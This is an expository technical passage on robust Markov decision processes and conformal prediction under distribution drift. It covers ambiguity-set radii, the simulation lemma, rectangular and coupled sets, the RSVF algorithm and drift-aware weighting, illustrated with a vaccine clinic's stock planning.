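So far, the clinic has planned for a single day. If unused doses can be stored, today's order also affects tomorrow's stock, and the clinic needs a rule for every stock level it might reach. The usual model for such problems is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has states, such as the number of doses in stock, and actions, such as the number to order. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ earns a reward $r(s,a)$ and leads to a random next state with probabilities $p_{s,a}$. A policy picks an action for every state. Its value in a state is the expected total of future rewards, where a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 every day is worth 100 in total.

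A robust planner puts an ambiguity set $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ around each estimated distribution and applies the robust Bellman update to every state:

$$v(s)\leftarrow\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,p^\top v\big].$$

Here $p^\top v$ is the expected value of the next state. The planner starts from any guess for $v$ and repeats the update. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so $v$ converges to the robust value. For rewards, this is the lowest expected total over the distributions in the sets. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) notes that the coverage argument carries over from one-step plans. Whenever the sets contain all the true distributions, the policy's expected total reward is at least its robust value.

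### One radius for each state and action

The radius of these sets is often an L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities and is at most 2. A radius of $\psi$ lets the worst-case distribution move up to $\psi/2$ of the probability from the best next states to the worst one.

The standard radius comes from a bound that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. The L1 distance between the estimate and the truth is twice the largest error in the total probability of any group of next states. With $n$ records, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this error exceeds $\psi/2$ to $e^{-n\psi^2/2}$ for any one group. With $S$ states there are $2^S$ groups. With $A$ actions there are also $SA$ state-action pairs, and all their sets must be right at the same time. A union bound adds up the failure probabilities, and setting the sum equal to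 $\delta$ gives

$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac2n\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}.$$

*Beyond Confidence Regions* gives an example with three states and one action. In ten visits to one state, the three possible next states were observed 3, 2 and 5 times. At 90% confidence, the radius is $\sqrt{0.2\log 240}$, or 1.05, which is more than half the largest possible distance. A set with this radius includes distributions that assign zero probability to the next state observed five times. For the same counts, the type-counting bound gave a KL radius of 0.71 nats.

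Larger problems need a great deal of data. With 100 states and 10 actions, a radius of 0.1 at 95% confidence requires about 16,000 records for each of the 1,000 state-action pairs, or 16 million in total. Most of this comes from the $2^S$ factor. Raising the confidence to 99% adds only about 320 records per pair. The table shows how much data an analyst could save by knowing more about the problem.

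| What the analyst knows beforehand | Records per pair for the same protection |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15,844 |
| The ranking of the states from best to worst | 2,902 |
| Which 5 next states are possible for each pair | 2,674 |
| The exact value of every state | 1,981 |

The last row can't be used in a frequentist analysis, because the planner calculates the values from the same data. Analysts using the row above it are tempted to make the sets smaller by treating every transition missing from the data as impossible, as *Beyond Confidence Regions* did with the Hoeffding sets in its experiments. Like a KL ball, the smaller sets exclude any transition that is possible but was never observed.

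The clinic can make better use of its records by building one ambiguity set for demand and using it in every state. With stock levels from 0 to 100 and orders that raise the stock to at most 100, there are 5,151 state-action pairs, and 500 days of records leave most of them with no data. But only demand is uncertain, and it has the same distribution whatever the stock. The clinic can therefore use all 500 records to set the radius, which gives a Wasserstein radius of 6.1 doses. It doesn't need a union bound either, because only one set has to contain the true distribution.

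### How small errors compound

A model that is slightly wrong about each step can be very wrong about a long plan. To see how wrong, suppose we evaluate one policy under two models whose next-state distributions are never more than $\psi$ apart, with rewards between 0 and $R$. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the two models' values for the same state.

1. The values of a state differ for two reasons. The models disagree about how likely each next state is, and about what each next state is worth.
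2. The disagreement about probabilities adds at most $\gamma\psi/2$ times the gap between the highest and lowest value, since at most $\psi/2$ of the probability moves. All values lie between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$, so this is at most $\gamma\psi R/(2(1-\gamma))$.
3. The disagreement about what next states are worth adds at most $\gamma\Delta$.
4. Hence $\Delta\le\gamma\psi R/(2(1-\gamma))+\gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives

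$$\Delta\le\frac{\gamma\,\psi\,R}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Kearns and Singh introduced this result, the simulation lemma, in 2002. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives a version that also allows for errors in the rewards. A reward error of at most $\epsilon$ adds $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ to the bound, so it compounds much less than an error in the probabilities.

At $\gamma=0.99$ and a radius of 0.1, the bound is $495R$, which is vacuous because no policy can earn more than $100R$ in total. The bound is informative only if the radius is below about 0.02.

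Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why it is so loose. The argument lets the model misplace another $\psi/2$ of the probability at every step. At a radius of 0.1, it has misplaced all of the probability after 20 steps, and it keeps going. In fact, the distributions over states that the two models predict after $t$ steps must still overlap by at least $(1-\psi/2)^t$, which is 36% after 20 steps. Tracking this overlap gives a bound that two actual models can reach:

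$$\Delta\le\frac{R}{1-\gamma}-\frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-\psi/2)}.$$

The table compares the two bounds for a radius of 0.1 and a maximum reward of 1.

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 9.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 495 | 83.2 |

The tight bound is no longer vacuous at a discount factor of 0.99, but it still allows an 83% loss of value. This happens if a vaccine freezer earns 1 a day and never fails in the nominal model, but has a 5% chance of breaking for good each day in the true model. Lobel and Parr point out that such an error has the same effect as a lower discount factor. Here the factor falls from 0.99 to 0.94, and the planning horizon from about 100 days to about 17.

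To keep the loss below 10% of the highest possible value at $\gamma=0.99$, the planner needs a radius of 0.0022. With 100 states and 10 actions, the Weissman formula gives a radius that small only after about 31 million records per state-action pair.

These figures assume that one wrong step can eliminate all future reward, but in many problems the damage is temporary. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, show that the loss from one robust update is at most half the radius times the gap between the highest and lowest value, as used in step 2. If the best and worst states differ by only two days' reward, because the clinic can always restock, the total loss at $\gamma=0.99$ and a radius of 0.1 is at most 9.9 rather than 83.2. An analyst should check how much the states' values differ before deciding that a radius is too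 large for a long plan.

A model can also have a small prediction error but a large L1 distance from the truth. Developers train models to make small prediction errors, while the theory needs a small L1 distance. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that this mismatch, rather than the accumulation of errors, is probably why learned models fail over long horizons. A model that always predicts 5.1 degrees when the true temperature is 5.0 has a tiny prediction error, but its L1 distance from the truth is 2, the maximum. A low average prediction error is therefore no reason to choose a small L1 radius. A Wasserstein radius suits such a model better because it measures how far off the predictions are.

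### When the worst case strikes everywhere at once

Each state-action pair has its own ambiguity set, and the worst-case distribution for one pair does not restrict the worst case for any other, so the planner can update one state at a time. Researchers call such sets rectangular. Their weakness is that they allow every estimate to be wrong in the most harmful direction at once, although independent sampling errors partly cancel.

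Suppose a vaccine shipment passes through ten depots. The clinic has estimated the average delay at each one, with independent normal errors and a standard error of one hour. To cover all ten true averages with 95% probability, a rectangular set must allow 2.58 extra hours at each depot, or 25.8 in total. A ball around the ten estimates with the same coverage allows at most 13.5 extra hours in total, because a large error at one depot leaves less room for errors at the others. If the clinic needs a certificate only for the total delay, 5.2 extra hours is enough.

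*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that joint confidence regions and maximum-likelihood estimates naturally lead to coupled sets like this ball. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proves that the smallest rectangular set around such a ball has a volume larger by a factor exponential in the number of states. That comparison overstates how large a rectangular set needs to be. The smallest box around the depots' ball would allow 42.8 extra hours, but a box built directly for 95% coverage needs to allow only 25.8.

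Coupled sets are harder to plan with. Grand-Clément proves that even evaluating a single policy over a general coupled set is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Kumar and colleagues argue that the usual proof of hardness does not apply to balls. They write the ball as a union of infinitely many rectangular sets, one for each way to divide the total radius among the state-action pairs, and use this to develop methods for evaluating a policy. They assume the radius is small enough to keep all probabilities valid.

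Other researchers couple the sets in ways that keep planning manageable:

- **A shared budget within each state.** One radius covers all the actions in a state, so the worst case cannot hit every action with full force. The best policy may then have to choose among actions at random. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) addresses the computation.
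- **A cap on the number of deviations.** *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012), by Mannor, Mebel and Xu, limits how many states may differ from the nominal model. With a cap of two, the depots could add only 5.2 hours.
- **Shared factors.** Every next-state distribution is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions, and each of these has its own ambiguity set.

A cap on the number of deviations suits breakdowns better than sampling error. Every estimated probability is at least slightly wrong, so a set that lets only two states deviate almost never contains the true model. Grand-Clément adds that in the version where the planner keeps count of past deviations, it has to observe when the probabilities have changed. The planner usually can't tell this from the next state alone.

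Grand-Clément proves that if rewards do not depend on the next state, a set with shared factors gives every policy the same worst-case value as the rectangular set around it. If rewards do depend on the next state, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single factor. Shared factors therefore help mainly by letting the analyst pool records from many states, as the clinic does with demand, which makes the radius smaller.

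A planner that uses rectangular sets may also miss the value of learning. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the planner doesn't know which is which. A policy based only on the current state can do no better than toss a coin each time, while one that also uses the first result chooses correctly from then on. At $\gamma=0.99$, using the first result raises the worst-case value from 24.9 to 49.3. The advantage disappears if the set also contains every mixture of the two models, because in the worst case both actions then lead to the good state half the time. When experts have named a few scenarios, it may therefore be better to plan for only those scenarios, with a policy that learns which one is true, than for a ball around them.

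### Credible sets and the RSVF algorithm

A Bayesian analyst can replace the Weissman radius with one computed from a posterior. *Beyond Confidence Regions* draws many samples of $p_{s,a}$ from the posterior, centres the set on their mean and takes the smallest radius for which the set contains a share $1-\delta/(SA)$ of the samples. For the counts 3, 2 and 5 with a uniform prior, this credible radius is about 0.6, compared with a Weissman radius of 1.05.

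Petrik and Russel argue that even credible sets are larger than necessary. As with one-step plans, coverage protects every policy at once, but the certificate requires a valid bound only for the policy the planner finally chooses and its value function. Covering many possibilities is hard to avoid in a frequentist analysis, because both the chosen policy and its value function change from one random data set to the next. A Bayesian analysis treats both as fixed once the data are known, so only the true probabilities are uncertain.

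This greatly weakens the requirement on the set. For a value function $v$, let $g(v)$ be the number that $p^\top v$ falls below with posterior probability $\delta/(SA)$. The set for that state-action pair is safe if it contains at least one distribution with $p^\top v\le g(v)$, even if it excludes the true distribution. For a single value function, one such distribution is enough, and the radius can be zero.

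In the example with three states, suppose the next state seen five times is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The posterior mean of the next state's value is then 0.46. With the confidence divided among three pairs as before, the lowest value is 0 in the Weissman set and about 0.16 in the credible set, while $g(v)$ is about 0.22. All three are valid lower bounds, and $g(v)$ is the tightest.

The difficulty is that the value function depends on the sets and the sets depend on the value function. The paper's algorithm, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), therefore alternates between them:

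1. Start a list with one plausible value function.
2. For each state and action, build the smallest L1 ball that is safe for every value function on the list.
3. Solve the robust MDP with these balls.
4. If the balls are also safe for the resulting value function, stop. Otherwise, add that function to the list and return to step 2.

RSVF may never stop by itself, so the paper suggests ending it after a fixed number of rounds and using the credible set for any pair that is still unsafe.

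The first test had a single decision with five next states, worth 1 to 5. The target allowed the robust value to be too high on 5% of data sets. This never happened in 200 simulated data sets with Hoeffding or credible sets, so both gave up more value than the target required. With RSVF, it happened on about 5% of them, as intended. The simulation drew the true probabilities from the same prior that the Bayesian methods used, so the test doesn't show what happens when the prior is wrong.

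In full decision problems, no method had any violations, not even RSVF, which gave the tightest bounds. This is probably partly because the union bound gives each pair only a small share of the allowed failures, and rectangular sets then assume that all the errors do harm together. One problem used 100 simulated data sets, and no violations in 100 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to 3%.

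*Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) recalculates its ambiguity sets while the plan is running. The sets initially cover every type of threat on a prepared list. They shrink as observations arrive and the method removes types that are implausible under the posterior.

### Width matters more than volume

The percentile criterion states directly what a cautious planner wants, which is the policy with the highest value that it reaches with posterior probability $1-\delta$. Finding this policy exactly is NP-hard, so researchers use robust MDPs to approximate it. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, bound how much this costs. If the sets have the required coverage, the robust value falls short of the best possible guarantee by at most

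$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\times\text{the largest width of any set},$$

where the width is the difference between the highest and lowest expected value of the next step, including its reward, over the set. A set can therefore be large in directions that don't affect the value without making the guarantee worse. Their method first solves the nominal problem to estimate what each next state is worth. It then reshapes the balls to be narrow in that direction and recalculates the radius that gives coverage.

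Russel and colleagues tested an earlier version of this idea on RiverSwim, a small standard problem, with 100 records for each state and action. At 95% confidence, reshaping raised the guaranteed value from 2,278 to 21,591 for the Bayesian L1 sets, but only from 490 to 655 for the L1 Hoeffding sets. Before reshaping, all three kinds of frequentist set gave the same guaranteed value, 490.18, which suggests that they were so large that the data had no effect on the guarantee. The frequentist bounds assume that the analyst fixes the shape before seeing the records, so it is safer to estimate the shape from separate data.

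Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do without an explicit set. For each action, they calculate the expected value of the next step under many posterior samples and use a low percentile of the results, the value at risk. They prove that the sets this implies do not grow with the number of states, while credible regions can. In large samples with 100 possible next states, a 95% credible ellipsoid extends 11.1 standard errors in every direction, while the set implied by the value at risk extends only 1.64. Using one degree of freedom to set a KL radius gives the same reduction.

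Both papers use an example with one uncertain step, where the goal is to guarantee a value with 80% confidence. Two likely outcomes earn 0.25 and an unlikely one loses 1. Behzadian and colleagues report a guarantee of −0.06 for an ordinary ball and 0.16 for a reshaped one. Lobo and colleagues report 0.025 for an ordinary ball and 0.17 for the value at risk. The best possible guarantee, which can be computed exactly in this example, is 0.153. The guarantees from the reshaped ball and the value at risk are therefore slightly too high, probably because they are estimated from a limited number of posterior samples. An analyst who uses a percentile of samples should draw enough of them to make this error negligible, especially when a union bound requires a percentile far out in the tail.

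### Likelihood thresholds for learned models

When there are too many states to count visits to each one, the planner usually learns a single model that covers them all, such as a physical formula with unknown parameters or a neural network. The ambiguity set can then hold every model that explains the data almost as well as the best one. With $N$ candidate models and $L(M)$ the probability of the recorded transitions under model $M$, the set is

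$$\Big\{M:\ \log L(M)\ \ge\ \max_{M'}\log L(M')-\log\frac N\delta\Big\}.$$

This extends the likelihood set for one-step plans. There, a radius of $r$ nats allowed the log-likelihood of $n$ records to fall by $nr$.

*Beyond Confidence Regions* objects that likelihood sets lack finite-sample guarantees. For a finite list of candidates that includes the true model $P$, however, there is a short proof:

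1. For any candidate $M$, the ratio $L(M)/L(P)$ has an expected value of at most 1 when $P$ is true.
2. By Markov's inequality, the ratio exceeds $N/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/N$.
3. Adding this up over all $N$ candidates, the probability that any of them beats the true model by more than $\log(N/\delta)$ is at most $\delta$. Otherwise, the true model is in the set.

The proof holds even when the records are dependent, as in one long run where each action depends on what happened before, because the expected ratio is at most 1 at every step, whatever the history. A single threshold covers all states and actions, so the proof needs no union bound over state-action pairs.

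The threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A model with three parameters, each limited to 100 values, has a million versions. At 95% confidence its threshold is 16.8 nats, regardless of the number of states in the problem. With 1,000 records, that is 0.017 nats per record. A small neural network with 10,000 parameters of 16 bits each has $2^{160{,}000}$ versions, and its threshold is about 111,000 nats. With 1,000 records, the set would admit models that explain the data extremely badly. Grouping nearly identical networks together leaves far fewer candidates to count, but the threshold still grows with the richness of the class.

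A small model class therefore gives a small set, but the proof assumes the class contains the true model. If it doesn't, more data can make things worse by shrinking the set around the best wrong model. The likelihood also doesn't directly constrain the model in states the old policy never visited.

Finding the worst model in such a set is easy for a short list but hard for neural networks, so developers often train an ensemble, several networks on the same data, and use their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds ambiguity sets from an ensemble of value estimates. In small test problems with little data, sets that followed the pattern of disagreement produced up to 75% more reward than boxes that treated each estimate separately. Ellipsoids that covered 90% of the ensemble consistently did better than those that covered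 all of it, probably because they left out a few extreme estimates. The 90% is a share of the ensemble, not the probability that the set contains the true values. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, in which case even a set that covers all of them would miss the true values.

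## Adjusting the radius when the world drifts

The formulas so far assume that the records come from the distribution the plan will face. If that distribution changes over time, collecting more records shrinks the radius while the average record gets further out of date.

Suppose the clinic's demand starts between 0 and 50 doses and then rises by half a dose every day. The clinic centres a Wasserstein ball on all its records and uses the 95% radius for stable demand, which is $136/\sqrt n$ doses after $n$ days.

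| Days of records | Radius (doses) | How far the average record lags behind tomorrow (doses) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30.4 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 19.2 | 12.8 |
| 66 | 16.7 | 16.8 |
| 100 | 13.6 | 25.3 |

After 50 days, the ball still usually contains tomorrow's distribution. After 66 days, the lag alone equals the radius, so coverage is at most about 50%. After 100 days, coverage is practically zero, although the clinic has more data and still reports 95%.

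### Drift bounds and effective sample size

To repair the guarantee, the analyst has to assume something about the speed of change, such as a drift bound $\rho$ on how far the true distribution moves per period in Wasserstein distance. A record that is $j$ periods old then comes from a distribution at most $j\rho$ away from tomorrow's. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann, 2026) uses a more general drift profile, which sets a limit $\theta_j$ for records of each age, such as $\theta_j=\rho j^\eta$ with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. A mean that follows a random walk moves about $\sqrt j$ steps in $j$ periods, which corresponds to $\eta=1/2$. But a random walk can exceed any such limit by chance, so the profile is then only a guide to the weights and the guarantee does not strictly apply.

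The analyst can also give old records less weight. If the record of age $j$ has weight $w_j$ and the weights add up to 1, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

Equal weights on 50 records give 50, and putting all the weight on one record gives 1.

### The concentration bound under drift

Let $\hat P_w$ be the weighted empirical distribution, $P$ tomorrow's distribution and $D$ the largest distance between two possible outcomes. For the ordinary Wasserstein distance, the bound that Keehan and colleagues prove is

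$$\Pr\{W(\hat P_w,P)\ge\varepsilon\}\le\exp\left(-\frac{2n_{\text{eff}}}{D^2}\Big(\varepsilon-\sum_j w_j\theta_j-c\,n_{\text{eff}}^{-q}\Big)_+^2\right).$$

The subscript $+$ replaces a negative number by zero. The exponent $q$ is just below 1/2 in one or two dimensions and $1/m$ in $m\ge3$, and $c$ is an unspecified constant. Setting the right side to $\beta$ gives the radius:

$$\varepsilon=\underbrace{c\,n_{\text{eff}}^{-q}+D\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\beta)}{2n_{\text{eff}}}}}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{\sum_j w_j\theta_j}_{\text{weighted drift}}.$$

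The sampling error has the same form as in a stable world, with the effective sample size in place of the number of records. The proof pairs each record with an imaginary one drawn from tomorrow's distribution. Because the imaginary records all come from that one distribution, the usual theory limits their distance from it. Swapping the real records back in increases this distance, on average, by at most the weighted drift. Keehan and colleagues note that simple examples reach this limit, so a better proof would not remove the drift term. The theorem requires bounded outcomes, independent records and a known drift profile.

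### How far back the clinic should look

Suppose the whole pattern of the clinic's demand slides up or down by at most 0.5 doses a day. The simplest weighting is a window, which gives equal weight to the last $s$ days and ignores the rest. The average age in the window is $(s+1)/2$ days, so the 95% radius is

$$\varepsilon(s)=\frac{136}{\sqrt s}+0.25(s+1).$$

| Window (days) | Sampling error | Weighted drift | Radius (doses) |
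|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.9 | 2.8 | 45.7 |
| 20 | 30.4 | 5.3 | 35.6 |
| 42 | 21.0 | 10.8 | 31.7 |
| 100 | 13.6 | 25.3 | 38.8 |
| 500 | 6.1 | 125.3 | 131.3 |

A 42-day window gives the smallest radius, about 32 doses. Any window from 30 to 60 days gives a radius within about a dose of that minimum. Using all 500 days gives a radius larger than the whole range of demand, so the ball contains every possible distribution.

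Even the best window leaves the clinic with a weak guarantee. If the 42 records matched the outbreak distribution exactly, the planner would order 88 doses and report a robust value of 72 a day, which is less than the 80 it could guarantee with no records.

### Triangular weights

A window treats a record from 42 days ago as being as good as yesterday's and one from 43 days ago as worthless. Keehan and colleagues look for the weights that give the strongest guarantee at a given radius. In a slightly simplified form of their bound, this means maximizing

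$$n_{\text{eff}}\Big(\varepsilon-\sum_j w_j\theta_j\Big)_+^2.$$

The best weights fall in proportion to the drift and stop at zero. With a constant drift bound, they form a triangle:

$$w_j\propto\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\rho}-j\right)_+.$$

A record therefore gets some weight as long as its possible drift, $j\rho$, is smaller than the radius. Under the same conditions, the best window reaches back only about two thirds as far.

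To compare schemes for the clinic, we need a bound that allows unequal weights. In one dimension, the average sampling distance is at most $50/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$ doses, so the radius is $172/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$ plus the weighted drift. This bound is somewhat looser than the formula for windows.

| Scheme | Best setting | Effective sample size | Average age (days) | Radius (doses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
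| Window | last 49 days | 49 | 25 | 37.1 |
| Exponential smoothing | 4% on the newest day | 49 | 25 | 37.1 |
| Triangle | last 70 days | 53 | 24 | 35.7 |

Exponential smoothing multiplies the weight by a fixed factor for each day of age. It performs the same as the window because a smoothing rate of $2/(s+1)$ gives the same effective sample size and average age as a window of $s$ days. The triangle is better on both measures, but it saves only 1.4 doses. Allowing for drift matters far more than the choice between these schemes.

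For other drift profiles, the best weights are curved and depend on the exponent $\eta$ and the order $p$ of the Wasserstein distance, which is 1 for average moves and 2 for root-mean-square moves. Keehan and colleagues prove that if $\eta p$ is between 1 and 2, a well-tuned triangle does at least as well as any window or smoothing rate and achieves at least 125/128, or about 98%, of the maximum value of the quantity being optimized. That quantity is in the exponent of the failure probability, so at worst a bound of 5% becomes 5.4%. The 98% figure assumes that the analyst has chosen the best length for the triangle and that the drift profile is right. The proof doesn't cover a random walk with $p=1$, for which $\eta p=1/2$, but in numerical calculations the triangle's efficiency is at least 95% for $\eta p$ from 1/4 to 7/2.

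### Why the radius follows the cube root of the drift

In a window of $s$ periods, the drift grows like $\rho s$ and the sampling error shrinks like $1/\sqrt s$. The two balance when $s$ is proportional to $\rho^{-2/3}$, and both are then proportional to $\rho^{1/3}$. For the clinic, with the first formula:

| Drift bound (doses a day) | Best window (days) | Radius (doses) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 904 | 6.8 |
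| 0.05 | 195 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 42 | 31.7 |
| 5 | 9 | 70.3 |

Halving the radius requires the world to change one-eighth as fast. Doubling the drift bound raises the radius by only about 26%, so an error in the bound is less damaging than it may seem.

Keehan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the radius that scales this way when drift is moderate and there is enough history. When drift is very fast, it is best to use only the latest record, and the radius grows in proportion to $\rho$. When drift is very slow and the data have many dimensions, the radius follows $\rho^{2q/3}$. In ten dimensions this is $\rho^{1/15}$, so halving the drift reduces the radius by less than 5%.

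The cube root also appears in problems without ambiguity sets. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, trace it to 1990s work on classifiers, where the error scales with the cube root of a known bound on drift and no method can improve on that rate. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, prove matching upper and lower bounds with the same exponent for prediction intervals. Better weighting of old data is therefore unlikely to improve on the cube-root rate.

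When the world drifts, the radius cannot shrink to zero as records accumulate, as it does in a stable world. Suppose demand has been exactly 50 doses every day and will be 50.5 tomorrow. Every weighting of the records gives a nominal distribution with all its probability at 50, so the ball around it needs a radius of at least 0.5 to contain tomorrow's distribution.

### Where plain averaging wins

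Keehan and colleagues tested their weights on a newsvendor who sells up to ten products to 1,000 consumers. The market has a usual and an unusual pattern of demand, and in both, the probability that a consumer buys a given product takes a random step of at most $\delta$ each period. Each of the 3,000 simulations had 100 periods of history. They used the last 30 periods to tune each method's parameters, including the radius and drift bound, by the cost of the resulting orders.

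With one product and very little drift, plain averaging of all the records had the lowest cost. The weighted method is equivalent to plain averaging when the weights are equal and the radius is zero, but noise in the tuning sometimes led to other settings. With moderate or greater drift, the weighted method did best and plain averaging did badly. With ten products, the weighted method cost about 11% less than exponential smoothing at $\delta=0.05$ and about 15% less at $\delta=0.1$. Triangular weights did about as well as the optimal ones.

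Another method puts a separate ball around each record and plans for the distributions that lie in all of them. The weighted method always outperformed it. The ball around each record doesn't shrink as more records are added, so the intersection stays large even in a stable world.

The experiment measured cost, but not how often the ambiguity set contained the next distribution. The radius was tuned to keep the cost of past orders low. The test period also had the same kind of drift as the tuning period, which is the most favourable case for any tuned method.

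### Adjusting after every miss

Adaptive conformal methods need no drift bound. They set a limit on the next outcome, such as tomorrow's demand, and adjust it after seeing whether the outcome stayed within it. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the idea. In one common version, the limit $q_t$ changes by

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta(e_t-\alpha),$$

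where $e_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target miss rate and $\eta$ is now a step size. With a target of 5% and a step size of 10 doses, the clinic raises its limit by 9.5 doses after a miss and lowers it by 0.5 after any other day.

The miss rate then approaches 5% however demand changes. No miss can happen when the limit is above 100, and every day is a miss when it is below zero, so the limit stays close to the range from 0 to 100 and its increases and decreases must nearly cancel. For the clinic, the number of misses in the first $T$ days is always within 11 of $0.05T$, which is between 14 and 36 misses in 500 days.

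This guarantee is about realized demand. An ambiguity set concerns a plan's expected cost, which the clinic never observes, so the clinic cannot correct the radius after each failure in the same way. It could apply the rule to how often the actual daily cost exceeds a budget, but that would not guarantee a bound on the expected cost.

Long-run coverage also allows failures to cluster. A 5% miss rate is about 18 days a year, and those days could all fall in one epidemic. If the clinic's limit is 60 when demand jumps to 100 and stays there, the limit will be too low for five days in a row with a step size of 10, and for 43 days with a step size of 1. A larger step reacts faster but makes the limit fluctuate more in quiet times.

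A rule can meet the long-run coverage target without using any information. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who alternates between a range that includes every outcome and an empty one. If the range is empty on one day in twenty, long-run coverage is exactly 95%. Liang and colleagues therefore measure how far coverage is from its target on each day and add up the gaps, so too much coverage on one day cannot make up for too little on another.

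In practice, adaptive methods can do much better than their guarantee. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks with 90% intervals, and showed results for four where a fixed method clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage over two-year stretches stayed within ordinary random variation. At their step size, the theorem allows a miss rate as high as 46% over the first 500 days.

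Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that forcing the long-run miss rate very close to its target makes daily coverage less accurate. Even for a forecaster who knows the true distribution and misses with probability 5% each day, the number of misses in 1,000 days has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 7. A rule that always keeps the count closer to 50 has to cover too much on some days and too little on others, even in a stable world. They also find that holding the long-run miss rate to within a multiple of $1/\sqrt T$ of its target does not make daily coverage errors accumulate at a faster rate, but any tighter limit does. Their method uses ordinary conformal prediction and intervenes only when the count is about to leave the allowed range.

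Other methods aim for good performance over short intervals. Bhatnagar and colleagues start a new copy of the adaptive rule every period, give each copy a limited lifetime and combine the copies according to their recent results. Their guarantee holds over every interval, but it concerns a measure of prediction loss and does not directly limit the number of misses. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) also has bounds for short intervals, which adapt to the size of the shift even when it is not known in advance.

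### Weighted conformal prediction

Weighting gives a guarantee for the next outcome itself, if the analyst is willing to assume that drift is small. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give recent errors more weight when setting a prediction interval. For independent records, they prove that the loss of coverage is at most

$$\frac{2\sum_j w_j\,d_j}{1+\sum_j w_j},$$

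where the weights lie between 0 and 1 and need not add up to 1. Here $d_j$ is the total variation distance between the distribution $j$ periods ago and the next one, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any event. The analyst has to fix the weights without looking at the data.

This bound is $(n_{\text{eff}}-1)\tau$ when the weights fall by a constant factor and the distribution changes by at most $\tau$ per day in total variation. For an effective sample size of 49 and a change of 0.1 percentage points a day, a nominal 95% interval could lose 4.8 points of coverage. A smaller effective sample would reduce this loss but make coverage less predictable. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) states that the spread of coverage between data sets scales as $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$. For an effective sample size of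 49, the standard deviation of coverage is about 3 points.

In a test on Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while that of the weighted intervals stayed close to it. Barber and colleagues state that this result assumes the weighted sum of distances is small. If nothing drifts, the weights do not reduce coverage on average.

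An analyst who calibrates a radius on past periods also has to keep them in chronological order. Guo points out that splitting rolling financial data at random leaks future information into the calibration and invalidates the guarantee.

### Sudden changes and dependent records

A drift bound of half a dose a day does not cover a sudden jump in demand, such as when a nearby clinic closes overnight. Even after such a jump, it is often better to keep the older records. Suppose the clinic knows that demand rose by 5 doses ten days ago, and it has 500 earlier records. The last ten days alone give a 95% radius of 43 doses. Using all 510 records gives a radius of about 11, made up of 6 doses of sampling error and 4.9 of weighted drift. The old records are worth discarding only if the change was large or there are already many new records.

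When nobody knows whether or when a change occurred, the planner has to detect it from the data. Liang and colleagues keep a limit fixed and count the misses in every recent block of days. If the count in any block is too far from its expected value, the method starts again with new data. It checks many blocks because too many misses in one month and too few in the next can cancel out. The total daily coverage error over $T$ days with $N$ sudden changes grows roughly as $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$, which is the best possible rate.

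The theorem's constants are far too conservative for direct use. With a 5% miss rate, its alarm threshold would require misses on more than 880 consecutive days, so a clinic would have to set the threshold by simulation. Restarting also has a drawback, because it raises the radius back to its small-sample value. Even without further drift, the clinic would need 18 days of new records to bring the radius down to 32 doses.

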